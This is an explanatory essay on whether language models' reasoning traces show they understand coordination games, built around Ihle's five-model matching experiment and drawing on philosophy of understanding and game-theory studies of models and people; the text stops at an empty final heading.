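# Do chain-of-thought reasoning traces show that language models understand the game they are asked to play?

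## The experiment, the disputed trace and the argument drawn from it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. When such a model plays a game, its trace often contains a correct description of the rules, the textbook name for that kind of game and a guess at what the other players will do. Some readers take such passages as proof that the model understands the game. Others answer that a program trained on enough writing about games would produce them whether or not it understood the game. The main case here is the coordination game, in which players do best by making matching choices, usually without communicating. A small experiment from October 2025 set off such a dispute among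 its readers.

### Five models and 75 prompts

Håvard Tveit Ihle's *Can LLMs Coordinate?* (2025) reports a test of whether large language models (LLMs) from different companies can match one another's answers without communicating. Ihle, a former astrophysicist who works on machine learning at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, called it a quick experiment and admitted he put little effort into choosing the prompts. He published the post on 15 October on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the writing is about AI.

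The five players were GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI and R1 from DeepSeek, all among the leading models of the time. Ihle gave each of them the same 75 short prompts, which ranged from the concrete ("A number between 1 and 10") to the abstract ("A surprising word"). He used a system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message, to tell each model that it was playing a coordination game with other AI models. It would earn one point for each other model whose answer was exactly the same string of characters, so it should choose what it thought the others would choose. It was also told to output only its answer. Before comparing the answers, Ihle put them in lower case and removed the punctuation, so the scoring was slightly more forgiving than the rule given to the models.

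With four other players, a model could earn at most 4 points on a prompt and 300 over the whole set. GPT-5 came first with 138 points, an average of 1.84 per prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 earned 128 each, DeepSeek R1 earned 127, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 123, or 1.64 per prompt.

The totals add up to 644. Each agreement between two models gives both a point, so the models agreed 322 times out of a possible 750 (ten pairs of models, 75 prompts), or about 43 per cent. First and last place are 15 points apart, which is too little to rank the models by when each gave only one answer to each of 75 prompts.

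Some of the matches are striking. Asked for a number between 1 and 10, all five models answered "7". For "An unusual phrase", four of the five gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence without a meaning. Four answered "Springfield" for "A minor town in the USA", and all five answered "pond" for "A minor lake", though it is not an obvious reply. Ihle found this last match the most interesting. The usual way to match a stranger is to name the most famous example of the thing, but a lake that everybody thinks of is hardly a minor lake.

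Other rounds went badly. Ihle had expected full agreement on "A moon", "An island", "An AI model" and "A string of length 2", but got it on none of them. Asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok". Asked for an animal, it answered "llama", while the other four divided between "dog" and "cat". Claude answered "None" to "The worst country", and the rest answered "North Korea". For "The funniest joke", DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 both wrote out the same joke about two hunters in full, at more than 400 characters, but their versions differed slightly. The strangest answers were to "A rich man". The five models answered "nothing", "A poor man", "and a poor man", "If I were a Rich Man" and "camel through the eye of a needle", so none of them scored.

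### Payoffs, equilibria and focal points

In game theory, a payoff is the reward that a player receives for a given combination of choices. In this game, if *s*ᵢ is the string that model *i* gives, then model *i*'s payoff is the number of other models *j* for which *s*ⱼ = *s*ᵢ, a whole number from 0 to 4.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If all five models answer "pond", each earns 4, and a model that switched to another answer would earn 0, so this is an equilibrium. A split is never an equilibrium, because a model in a group that is no larger than some other group gains by joining that other group. If three models answer "dog" and two answer "cat", for example, each "cat" model earns 1 and would earn 3 by switching to "dog". The only equilibria in which each model settles on a definite answer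 are therefore those in which all five agree.

That result gives a player little help in choosing an answer. Five models are in equilibrium whenever they all write the same string, whether it is "pond", "Lake Tahoe", "llama" or any other string of letters, and the payoffs are identical. A player who knew the rules perfectly but nothing else would have no reason to prefer one string to another.

People still manage to solve such problems. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described asking students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon, at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station works because it stands out and each person can expect the other to notice this, even though the rules of the problem do not favour it over any street corner.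 Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

What stands out depends on who is playing. Ihle, writing from Norway, could not see why "Springfield" was such an obvious choice and wondered whether *The Simpsons* could explain it. Readers replied that more than thirty US states have a small town of that name. One pointed out that "Fairview" and "Midway" are even more common. But Springfield is also the capital of Illinois and the name of a sizeable city in Missouri, and Americans joke about how many Springfields there are. The models had chosen the most talked-about name over more common ones.

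### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it runs the tokens so far through the layers of its network and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A trace of 300 tokens takes 300 passes, and each pass after the first also uses the earlier part of the trace as input.

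When a model writes "pond", everything already in its trace can influence that word. The trace doesn't show the calculations inside each pass that select the tokens, and these may already favour "pond" before the trace has given any reason for it.

There are two ways to get a model to write such text, and the difference matters for how one reads it. The older way is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to work through a problem step by step, and the model complies as it would with a request for a summary or a poem. Text produced this way is an elicited rationale. The newer way is to train models to produce intermediate steps without being asked, largely by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and the text they write is a reasoning trace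 in the strict sense.

Both kinds of text are usually described as "reasoning", which can mislead. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of how the field borrows terms from psychology, observes that chain-of-thought "reasoning" in practice amounts to instructing a model to generate some text before the solution. It also notes that the paper that introduced the method granted that imitating human thought processes does not show that a network is "actually 'reasoning'", and left this as an open question. That paper was nevertheless titled *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

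All five of Ihle's players were reasoning models, and the system prompt forbade any explanation in the answer. The text they wrote before answering was therefore a reasoning trace, not an explanation someone had requested. It earned no points, and the other players could not see it. People find such text persuasive partly because it resembles a private note, whereas a requested explanation may be tailored to please the person asking.

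### The exchange in the comments

Readers of the post disagreed about its findings. One said they would have done much worse than any of the models. Ihle thought the models were probably better at the task than a person answering quickly, but was still disappointed. Ihle had expected them to be especially strong because the task seemed closely related to predicting the next token and the models had presumably learned from much of the same data. No human players took part, so both comparisons with people were guesses.

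Another reader of the answers had concluded that the models misread the task, citing the five answers to the prompt "A rich man". None of them names a rich man. One continues the phrase, one gives its opposite, and two draw on a well-known saying and song about rich men. The reader suspected that the prompt had come straight after the system prompt with nothing to introduce it, and suggested putting the word "Prompt:" in front of it or including a worked example, such as the prompt "A fruit" with the response "Apple".

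Ihle doubted that this would change much, since models can tell a system prompt from a user's message. In Ihle's reading, the inspected traces made it clear that the models understood the task, and the odd answers appeared because a model sometimes found no obvious focal point and did its best to invent one. Ihle and the reader may have been talking about different things, since a player has to understand both what sort of thing counts as an answer to "A rich man" and that its answer should match the others'. The reader's proposed fixes mostly address the first requirement. A model could fully understand the matching rule and still take "A rich man" for the start of a phrase.

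A third commenter went further, accepting that the models had absorbed human-like focal points from their training data but denying that this was real coordination. To this commenter, it looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". On this view, the models do not think about each other, and their answers match because they reproduce the same common patterns. The commenter added that the experiment had no human results for comparison, no variations in prompt wording and no actual interaction, and that this design could not distinguish shared bias from mutual reasoning.

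Ihle replied that this was clearly more than shared bias, and that the models "understand the game they are playing", reason about it and try to find the responses on which the others will converge. As evidence, Ihle quoted the opening of Claude's trace for the prompt "An island". In it, Claude identifies a coordination game in which it must pick what other AI models would pick, notes that the prompt is open-ended and could refer to many things, and sets out to find the "most common, obvious, or schelling point answer". The quotation stops at the word "So", before Claude has mentioned any island. Ihle argued that because Schelling's name appears nowhere in the prompt, Claude must have recognised for itself what kind of problem it faced.

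Much of the rest does appear in the prompt. Compared with the instructions Claude had just received, the quoted lines divide as follows.

| In Claude's trace | In the system prompt |
|---|---|
| "This is a coordination game" | "You are playing a coordination game with other AI models" |
| "pick an answer that other AI models would also pick" | "choosing the answer you think other models will also choose" |
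| "The prompt is quite open-ended" | No counterpart |
| "schelling point answer" | No counterpart |

The game's name and aim came from Ihle, while Claude supplied the remark about open-endedness and the technical term. "An island" was also one of the four prompts on which Ihle had expected full agreement but did not find it, so the trace used to support the argument comes from a round in which coordination was at best partial. This does not count against Claude's understanding, since a player can understand a game thoroughly and still guess wrong. But the quoted trace does not come from the rounds with impressive results, and the reply includes no trace for "pond".

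Ihle ended the reply by conceding that it would be interesting to see what the models answer when the prompt requires a very short response but doesn't mention scoring or matching. The experiment had no such baseline.

### The argument in four premises

A forum reply is no place for numbered steps, and Ihle did not provide any. To get from the trace to the conclusion that Claude understands the game, however, the argument needs all of the following:

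1. The trace describes the game correctly.
2. The description goes beyond repeating the prompt.
3. The reasoning described in the trace produced the answer.
4. Choosing an answer by such reasoning is understanding the game.

As stated, the argument covers one model's answer to one prompt. Ihle's conclusion was about "the models", five in all, which gave 375 answers in total. Supporting that conclusion also requires assuming that the traces Ihle looked at are typical of the rest.

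The first premise is only about the text of the trace. Anyone who knows the rules can check whether the trace has the players, the choices and the scoring right. The complaint about "A rich man" bears at least partly on this premise, because a model that took the prompt for a phrase to complete would have misunderstood its options in that round, whatever it wrote about points.

The argument needs the second premise because a program could satisfy the first, and describe the game correctly, just by copying out its instructions. Ihle evidently saw this, since it would otherwise not matter that Schelling's name is absent from the prompt. It remains unclear how far beyond the prompt a description has to go. The system prompt had already used the words "coordination game", and a textbook would be likely to mention "Schelling point" next.

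The third premise is a claim about what caused Claude's answer, not only about the text of the trace. Claude might have written its paragraph about Schelling points and then named the same island it would have named without any game to play. The first two premises would then be true, but the charge of shared bias would remain unanswered. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects the information and steps that produced the answer, so the third premise is that this trace is faithful in the respect that matters here. A closer reading cannot establish this, because much of the computation happens inside the forward passes.

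The fourth premise concerns the meaning of "understanding". Two people could agree on every calculation that led Claude to its answer and still disagree about whether to call the result understanding. The commenter who contrasted "real coordination" with "statistical mimicry" had some standard in mind, and so did Ihle, who assumed that a player understands a game if it recognises the problem and searches for the answer that others will converge on. Neither said what a player must be able to do, beyond writing a passage like Claude's, to meet either standard.

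## What it means to understand a game

"Understanding a game" covers several abilities, which is why Ihle and the commenter who saw only shared bias could disagree about whether the models understood the game. People who have one of these abilities usually have the rest, so we don't need to separate them when a friend learns a card game, but language models can have some without the others.

### Six abilities in one small game

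Suppose two players each choose the north or south entrance of a station without communicating. Each earns 3 points if both choose north, 2 if both choose south, and nothing if they choose differently. Over the last 20 rounds, one player chose north nine times, and the other expects this habit to continue.

| Ability | In the station game | How a player can have it and lack the next |
|---|---|---|
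| Restating the rules | Reports the payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 correctly | Doesn't notice that they describe a coordination game |
| Naming the type of game | Calls it a coordination game | Can't work out what happens if both chose north and one then switches |
| Answering questions about hypothetical moves | Answers that both would then earn 0 | Has no idea what this partner will do |
| Predicting the other player | Puts the chance of north at 45 per cent | Goes south, because the partner probably will |
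| Choosing a best response | Goes north | Still goes north after the payoff for meeting there falls to 2 |
| Adjusting to changes | Switches to south | |

If *p* is the chance that the partner goes north, going north earns 3*p* on average and going south earns 2(1 − *p*), so north is the best response whenever *p* is above 0.4. When *p* is 0.45, the partner is more likely to go south, but north earns 1.35 on average and south only 1.10. A player who simply goes where the partner will probably go therefore makes the worse choice, even with a good prediction. If the payoff for meeting at the north entrance drops to 2 and *p* stays at 0.45, north earns only 0.90 and south becomes the better choice.

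The partner or the wording can change as well as the payoffs. With a new partner, the 20 rounds of history are nearly useless. Renaming the entrances "A" and "B" doesn't change the payoffs, but it may remove whatever made one entrance stand out, so a good player might reasonably choose differently.

A player can have some of these abilities without the others. Many people meet their friends at stations without having heard the term "coordination game", and a player who learns by trial and error may settle on the best entrance without making an explicit prediction.

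Ihle's experiment could not test prediction and best response separately. Every match had the same payoff, so a model that could predict the others' most common answer only had to give the same answer. The lines Ihle quoted from Claude's trace show the first two abilities in the table but contain no hypothetical move or prediction.

### Understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part affects the others. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, distinguishes this from merely having a true belief about what makes the difference, or learning it from someone else. In later work, he compared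 what a person grasps to a map whose values can vary. Someone who understands the system can change one value and work out how the others change.

Alison Hills calls the ability "cognitive control". Hills gives the example of a person who accepts, on somebody's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but who only vaguely grasps how the two claims are connected. This person can do little with the explanation except repeat it. A player could repeat the textbook advice to choose a focal point because the others will choose it too, with just as little grasp of the connection. To show understanding in Hills's sense, the player would have to be able to work out, for example, what to do if one of the others had never heard of the landmark.

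Some philosophers deny that understanding takes any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that even to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be someone who would have got the colour right had it been different. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". The disagreement matters little for games, because on either view a player who understands the game must give different answers when the facts change.

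Correct answers to "what if" questions are evidence that a player understands a game, provided the player could not have copied them. A reasoning trace can contain such answers. If a model writes that two of the other players might say "Hawaii", and that its own answer would then earn 2 points instead of 1, it has worked through a consequence of the rules. But a trace covers only the possibilities that the model writes about, which may be the ones its training text covers best, while an examiner can ask about the others.

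Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who understands something must be able to explain it. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons, whereas Grimm allows for understanding that a person can't put into words. Even on Zagzebski's view, a fluent explanation is not enough. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are quite wrong about it.

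The commenter's complaint that the models had absorbed their focal points from training data raises the further question of whether it matters where a grasp comes from. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn the many errors in a history book into truths, and thinks the reader could still come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard objects that a grasp has to come from a reliable source or method. Neither position rules out learning from text, which is how most people learn game theory.

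### Patterns of behaviour and the Chinese room

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that questions about belief were questions about patterns in behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and working out what it ought to do given those. Most people predict a chess computer's moves this way, by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. If the strategy works reliably across a wide range of situations, then for Dennett there is no deeper fact about whether the thing really has beliefs.

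By this standard, Claude understands Ihle's game if treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants points predicts its answers better than treating it as a device that names common islands. The two assumptions predict different answers when the rules change. If matching lost points, a player that wanted points would stop answering "7". A trace is also behaviour, but it is a small part of the pattern and is evidence of understanding only if the model's choices fit what it wrote.

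Ned Block, another American philosopher, objected in 1981 that a machine with nothing resembling intelligence could produce the same behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the one it needs. Critics usually reply that no such machine could exist, because the number of possible conversations is astronomically large. That reply is weak for the station game, which has only two options and three payoffs, so a short list of stored answers would be enough to play it well. An experimenter who wants to rule out stored answers therefore has to keep varying the numbers, the partners and the wording.

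In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and Searle follows the rules and passes out replies that a native speaker would accept, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols according to their shape.

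One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese even though the person inside does not. Searle answered that someone could memorise the book, do all the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. Another reply is that the symbols would acquire meaning if the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle thought the camera signals would just be more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about both replies.

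If Searle is right, no trace, perfect score or test described below can show that a model understands a game. His objection therefore doesn't explain the disagreement between Ihle and the commenter, because the commenter wanted a better experiment, which would be no use to someone who agreed with Searle. The objection may also be weaker for this game, because the moves are strings of characters and a player scores by producing the same string as another player. A model doesn't need to have seen a pond to write "pond" when other players do, but it does need to predict what they will write.

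### Looking for structure inside a model

The arguments from Block's machine and Searle's room both depend on how the replies are produced. Researchers can investigate this in language models through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings from this field to argue that models can literally understand. They too start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they describe three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature links many descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and keeps those facts up to date. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure that covers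 them all.

Their main example of keeping facts up to date comes from the board game Othello, in which a single move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. It still produced legal moves, even in parts of the game that the researchers had held back from its training. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes' error rates were as low as 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

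This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the board, though it writes no explanations. As an example of principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite a network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it developed a general method and got nearly all the unseen sums right. The equivalent in the station game would be a procedure inside the model that compares the two average payoffs for any numbers it receives.

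Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised answers, shortcuts and general procedures run side by side, and they do not conclude that models generally understand what they write about. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. Other researchers found a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms could override it when the premises were implausible. Good performance therefore can't show which mechanism was at work, and finding the right mechanism does not prove that it produced a particular answer. A trace can suggest what to look for inside the model, but the evidence has to come from measurements and interventions. Othello is also a simple case, with 64 squares and no hidden information, whereas a coordination game requires a player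 to anticipate someone else.

### Predicting the other player and acting on it

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent knows, believes or expects, and to predict its behaviour from that. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to what they do. They argue that both matter, but that most tests of language models measure only the first.

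They measured the first by the percentage of the partner's moves that a model predicted correctly. They measured the second by regret, the sum over *T* rounds of *r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is what the model earned in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is what the best possible player would have earned against the same partner. They also calculated the regret of a hypothetical player who always made the best response to the model's predictions. If this player's regret is low and the model's is high, the model predicted well but failed to use its predictions.

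The idea came from a simple experiment in which models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have a regret of about 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues also tested models against partners that never changed their move in Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match.

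| Model and game | Correct predictions | Regret per round had it acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Rock, Paper, Scissors | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Battle of the Sexes | 97.3% | 0.216 | 2.055 |
| Distilled R1 32B, Rock, Paper, Scissors | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Distilled R1 32B, Battle of the Sexes | 97.2% | 0.233 | 0.126 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted that its partner would play rock again but did hardly better than chance. Better predictions would not have solved the problem. In another test, researchers told Llama 3 70B exactly what its partner was about to do in Battle of the Sexes, and its regret was still 1.343 per round, compared with 0.211 for a simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs. Asking Llama 3 for a rationale roughly halved its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors, from 0.444 to 0.213, but raised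 it in Battle of the Sexes from 1.391 to 2.475.

The only reasoning model Riemer and colleagues tested, a smaller model that learned from DeepSeek's R1, showed the opposite pattern. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, this distilled R1 played almost perfectly but predicted much worse than Llama 2, which they found puzzling. One possible explanation is that they asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a poor prediction may show only that the model handled that question badly. Against a partner that changed its moves in response to the model's own, the model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.906, although it still did very well in Battle of the Sexes.

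Later work has adopted the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a "knowing-doing gap". *DialToM* (2026) applies it to conversation, with separate tasks for inferring a speaker's state of mind and for using that inference to forecast what happens next. *EnactToM* (2026) applies it to embodied agents. Under this distinction, a correct prediction in a reasoning trace is evidence of literal theory of mind only. To judge functional theory of mind, a reader also needs the payoffs and the model's choices, preferably over many rounds.

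### Testing the parts separately

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, wanted to check that models understood the rules before drawing conclusions from their play. Earlier researchers had asked models to explain their choices, but Fontana and colleagues thought this produced only after-the-fact justifications, which a model could make up even if it had misunderstood the task. They instead wrote a quiz on the rules (including what a player would earn from a given pair of moves), what had happened in earlier rounds, and the current totals.

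The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 mostly answered between 80 and 100 per cent of the quiz questions correctly. An earlier prompt left out the running totals, and Llama 2 did badly on questions about them because it had to add up the points itself. Its answers were almost perfect when the prompt included the totals. Wrong answers on a quiz can therefore result from weak arithmetic or an unhelpful prompt, as well as from a failure to grasp the rules.

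Passing the quiz did not guarantee sensible play. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defecting within about ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the full history of the game, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 returned to cooperating because it has a general bias toward cooperation and difficulty using long prompts. Llama 3 kept defecting even with the full history.

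*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from four coordination games, in which, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players share all their goals. It has 66 scenarios, with three multiple-choice questions about each. One tests what the model can work out about its surroundings, one tests theory of mind by asking what the partner intends or needs, and one asks for the best next action, which the paper calls joint planning. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, one cook is about to put the third and last onion in the pot, and the model has to work out what the other cook should do next.

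GPT-4 Turbo answered more than 80 per cent of the questions about surroundings correctly and did well on theory of mind, but no model reached 40 per cent on joint planning, and some of the open models did worse than random guessing. These scores are out of date, since they describe models from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. John Pavlus's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) notes that scientists still have not settled what such models are doing when they "reason". The way the benchmark divides up the task remains useful, whatever the scores are today.

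Agashe and colleagues also had models play whole games, including Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 13.3 when it wrote an interpretation of its partner's actions before each move and 10.3 otherwise. A specialised program scored 23.7 when it played with a copy of itself, but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two partners it had not played with before. GPT-4 Turbo scored much lower than the program when playing with its own copy, at 13.7, but higher with the same two unfamiliar partners, at 15.0 and 12.0.

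## Matching by shared habit and matching by reasoning about the other player

The specialised Hanabi program probably scored so well with its own copy because both players had the same habits. Language models from different companies learned from much of the same text, so they may also match without reasoning about each other. This is what the commenter on Ihle's post meant by "shared bias". If all five models would have answered "pond" to "A minor lake" without any mention of a game, their agreement is no evidence that they understood the game.

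### How alike models are when nobody asks them to match

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 requests that had many good answers. Different models often gave very similar responses, sometimes sharing long phrases. In the best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that nearly all the responses described time as either a river or a weaver.

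Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, thought the comparison behind these findings was too easy, because Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still passed the original similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained. But neither group collected answers from people, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

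Even so, their own results show that models giving their usual answers could do well in a game that rewarded them for choosing the same metaphor. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent used a river. Among the 617 responses that offered only one metaphor, the figure was 85.1 per cent. Two responses drawn at random from those 617 would both use a river about 72 per cent of the time (0.851 squared), although no model was trying to match another.

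### Three explanations of a match

If two players give the same answer in a coordination game, there are at least three possible reasons.

The simplest is shared habit. Each player gives the answer it would have given anyway, and the answers happen to coincide.

Another is level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that the other reasons one step less. A level-0 player chooses by habit. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose a share *q*(*a*) of level-0 players choose answer *a*. A level-1 player that answers *a* then matches with probability *q*(*a*), so it should give the most common habitual answer. Players at level 2 and above expect that answer and give it too. Steps beyond the first therefore don't change the answer in a matching game, so researchers need other games to measure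 how many steps a player takes.

The last is team reasoning, in which each player asks which rule would serve them both best if both followed it, instead of predicting what the other will do. Suppose the task is to name any positive number. People have various favourites, and 7 may be the most popular, but 1 stands out because it is the first. Players who both follow the rule of choosing the first number will both name 1, even if hardly anyone would name it without a reason to match.

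Researchers can separate these explanations by giving different groups of players the same question with different instructions. Under "pick", players simply choose an answer. Under "guess", they try to name what somebody else picked. Under "coordinate", two players earn a reward if their answers match. If 7 is the most common pick and players know this, the three explanations predict different results for the number question:

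| Explanation | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | Various numbers, with 7 the most common | The same mixture | The same mixture |
| Level-k reasoning | Various numbers, with 7 the most common | Nearly all 7 | Nearly all 7 |
| Team reasoning | Various numbers, with 7 the most common | Nearly all 7 | Nearly all 1 |

In *The Nature of Salience*, the economists Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared people who were just picking with people who were trying to match. They confirmed Schelling's suspicion that the two groups sometimes answer differently, so people who are trying to match do more than follow shared habits. But level-k reasoning could still explain the difference, because players might be wrong about each other's habits. Someone who mistakenly believes that most people pick 1 would answer 1 to match them, without any team reasoning.

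Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues therefore added the "guess" instruction in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). A player with mistaken beliefs about other people's picks should make the same mistake when guessing and when coordinating, whereas a team reasoner may answer the two tasks differently. Their Amsterdam experiment favoured team reasoning, while their Nottingham experiment favoured cognitive hierarchy theory, which resembles level-k reasoning but has players expect others to reason at a mixture of lower levels. People apparently use both methods, depending on the situation.

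The design works only for questions where the explanations predict different answers. If Paris is the first European capital that comes to mind, the most common pick, and the one that best fits a sensible rule, every kind of player will answer "Paris".

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure in these experiments is the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose answer *j*, then

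CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

If the answer from four of five models is "Springfield" and the fifth model's answer is different, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. A split of three and two gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 20 = 0.4. The index is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they are all different.

Ihle did not calculate this index, but since 322 of the 750 pairs of answers matched, its average over the 75 prompts is 0.43.

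The score of 0.43 alone doesn't show whether the instruction to match made any difference. Without it, the models might have scored 0.10, in which case most of their agreement came from trying to match, or they might still have scored 0.43. Comparing the result with chance doesn't help much, because two random strings of letters would almost never match, so nearly any score would look impressive. The experiment needs a control run of the same 75 prompts with no mention of a game, as Ihle acknowledged in reply to the commenter.

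### The missing baseline, with other questions

Nobody seems to have rerun Ihle's prompts in this way, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that includes the baseline. The researchers asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open-ended questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number. The baseline instruction required only a valid answer. A second offered a reward for matching a partner, and a third offered one for giving a different answer from the partner. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, for 28,800 answers in all. Ballestero and colleagues measured agreement in the same way as the coordination index.

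| Players | Pick | Coordinate | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The row for two different models is the closest to Ihle's experiment, and it partly supports both sides of the argument in the comments. When the models had no reason to match, they still agreed far more than people did, as the commenter suspected. But their agreement rose by 16 percentage points when they were rewarded for matching and fell by 28 when matching lost them the reward, so their answers depended on the game as well as on habit.

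By this measure, more than two-thirds of the models' agreement in the matching game was already there under "pick" (36 of 52 points). That probably overstates the role of habit, because the prompts for the two games told models to think thoroughly and the original "pick" prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction for the 14 models still available, agreement between different models under "pick" fell from 35 per cent to 26 per cent, about half of the agreement in the matching game.

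The averages also hide large differences. The figures below are for two copies of the same model.

| Model | Pick | Coordinate | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |

Gemma 3 is close to a pure case of shared habit. Its agreement rate stayed the same whether it had to match, had to differ or had no partner. Judged on the matching game alone, it would have looked like the best coordinator of the four models. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with its copy less often when it tried to match than when it didn't, but it clearly responded to the instruction to differ. Ihle also tested DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed their answers in the right direction in both games.

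The number question gives some evidence about how the models were matching. When told to "pick" a number, they answered "1" only 5.8 per cent of the time, making it the fourth most common answer. When told to "coordinate", they answered "1" 78.8 per cent of the time. The letter "e" likewise went from fifth place to 50.1 per cent of answers. A level-1 player with accurate beliefs would have chosen the most common pick, so these results look more like team reasoning, since 1 is the first number and "e" is the most common letter in English. But the experiment had no "guess" instruction, so the models may instead have had wrong beliefs about what other models pick. They may also have learned from books about game theory that people say "1" in this kind of game, which would be a habit too, but one that appears only when a model recognises the game.

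The game in which players had to differ is in some ways a better test, because shared habits lead players to the same answer, which loses. Sensible reasoning can also fail, since two copies of a model that both decide to avoid famous cities may well choose the same obscure one. The safe method is to choose at random. A player who gives each of *n* options the same chance will differ from its partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the partner does.

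Models could have avoided matching more often than they did. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies of a model agreed 12 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the same models in the actual game. People agreed only 4 per cent of the time, but they have more varied habits, so their better score doesn't show that they reasoned better.

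### Models and people on the same 28 questions

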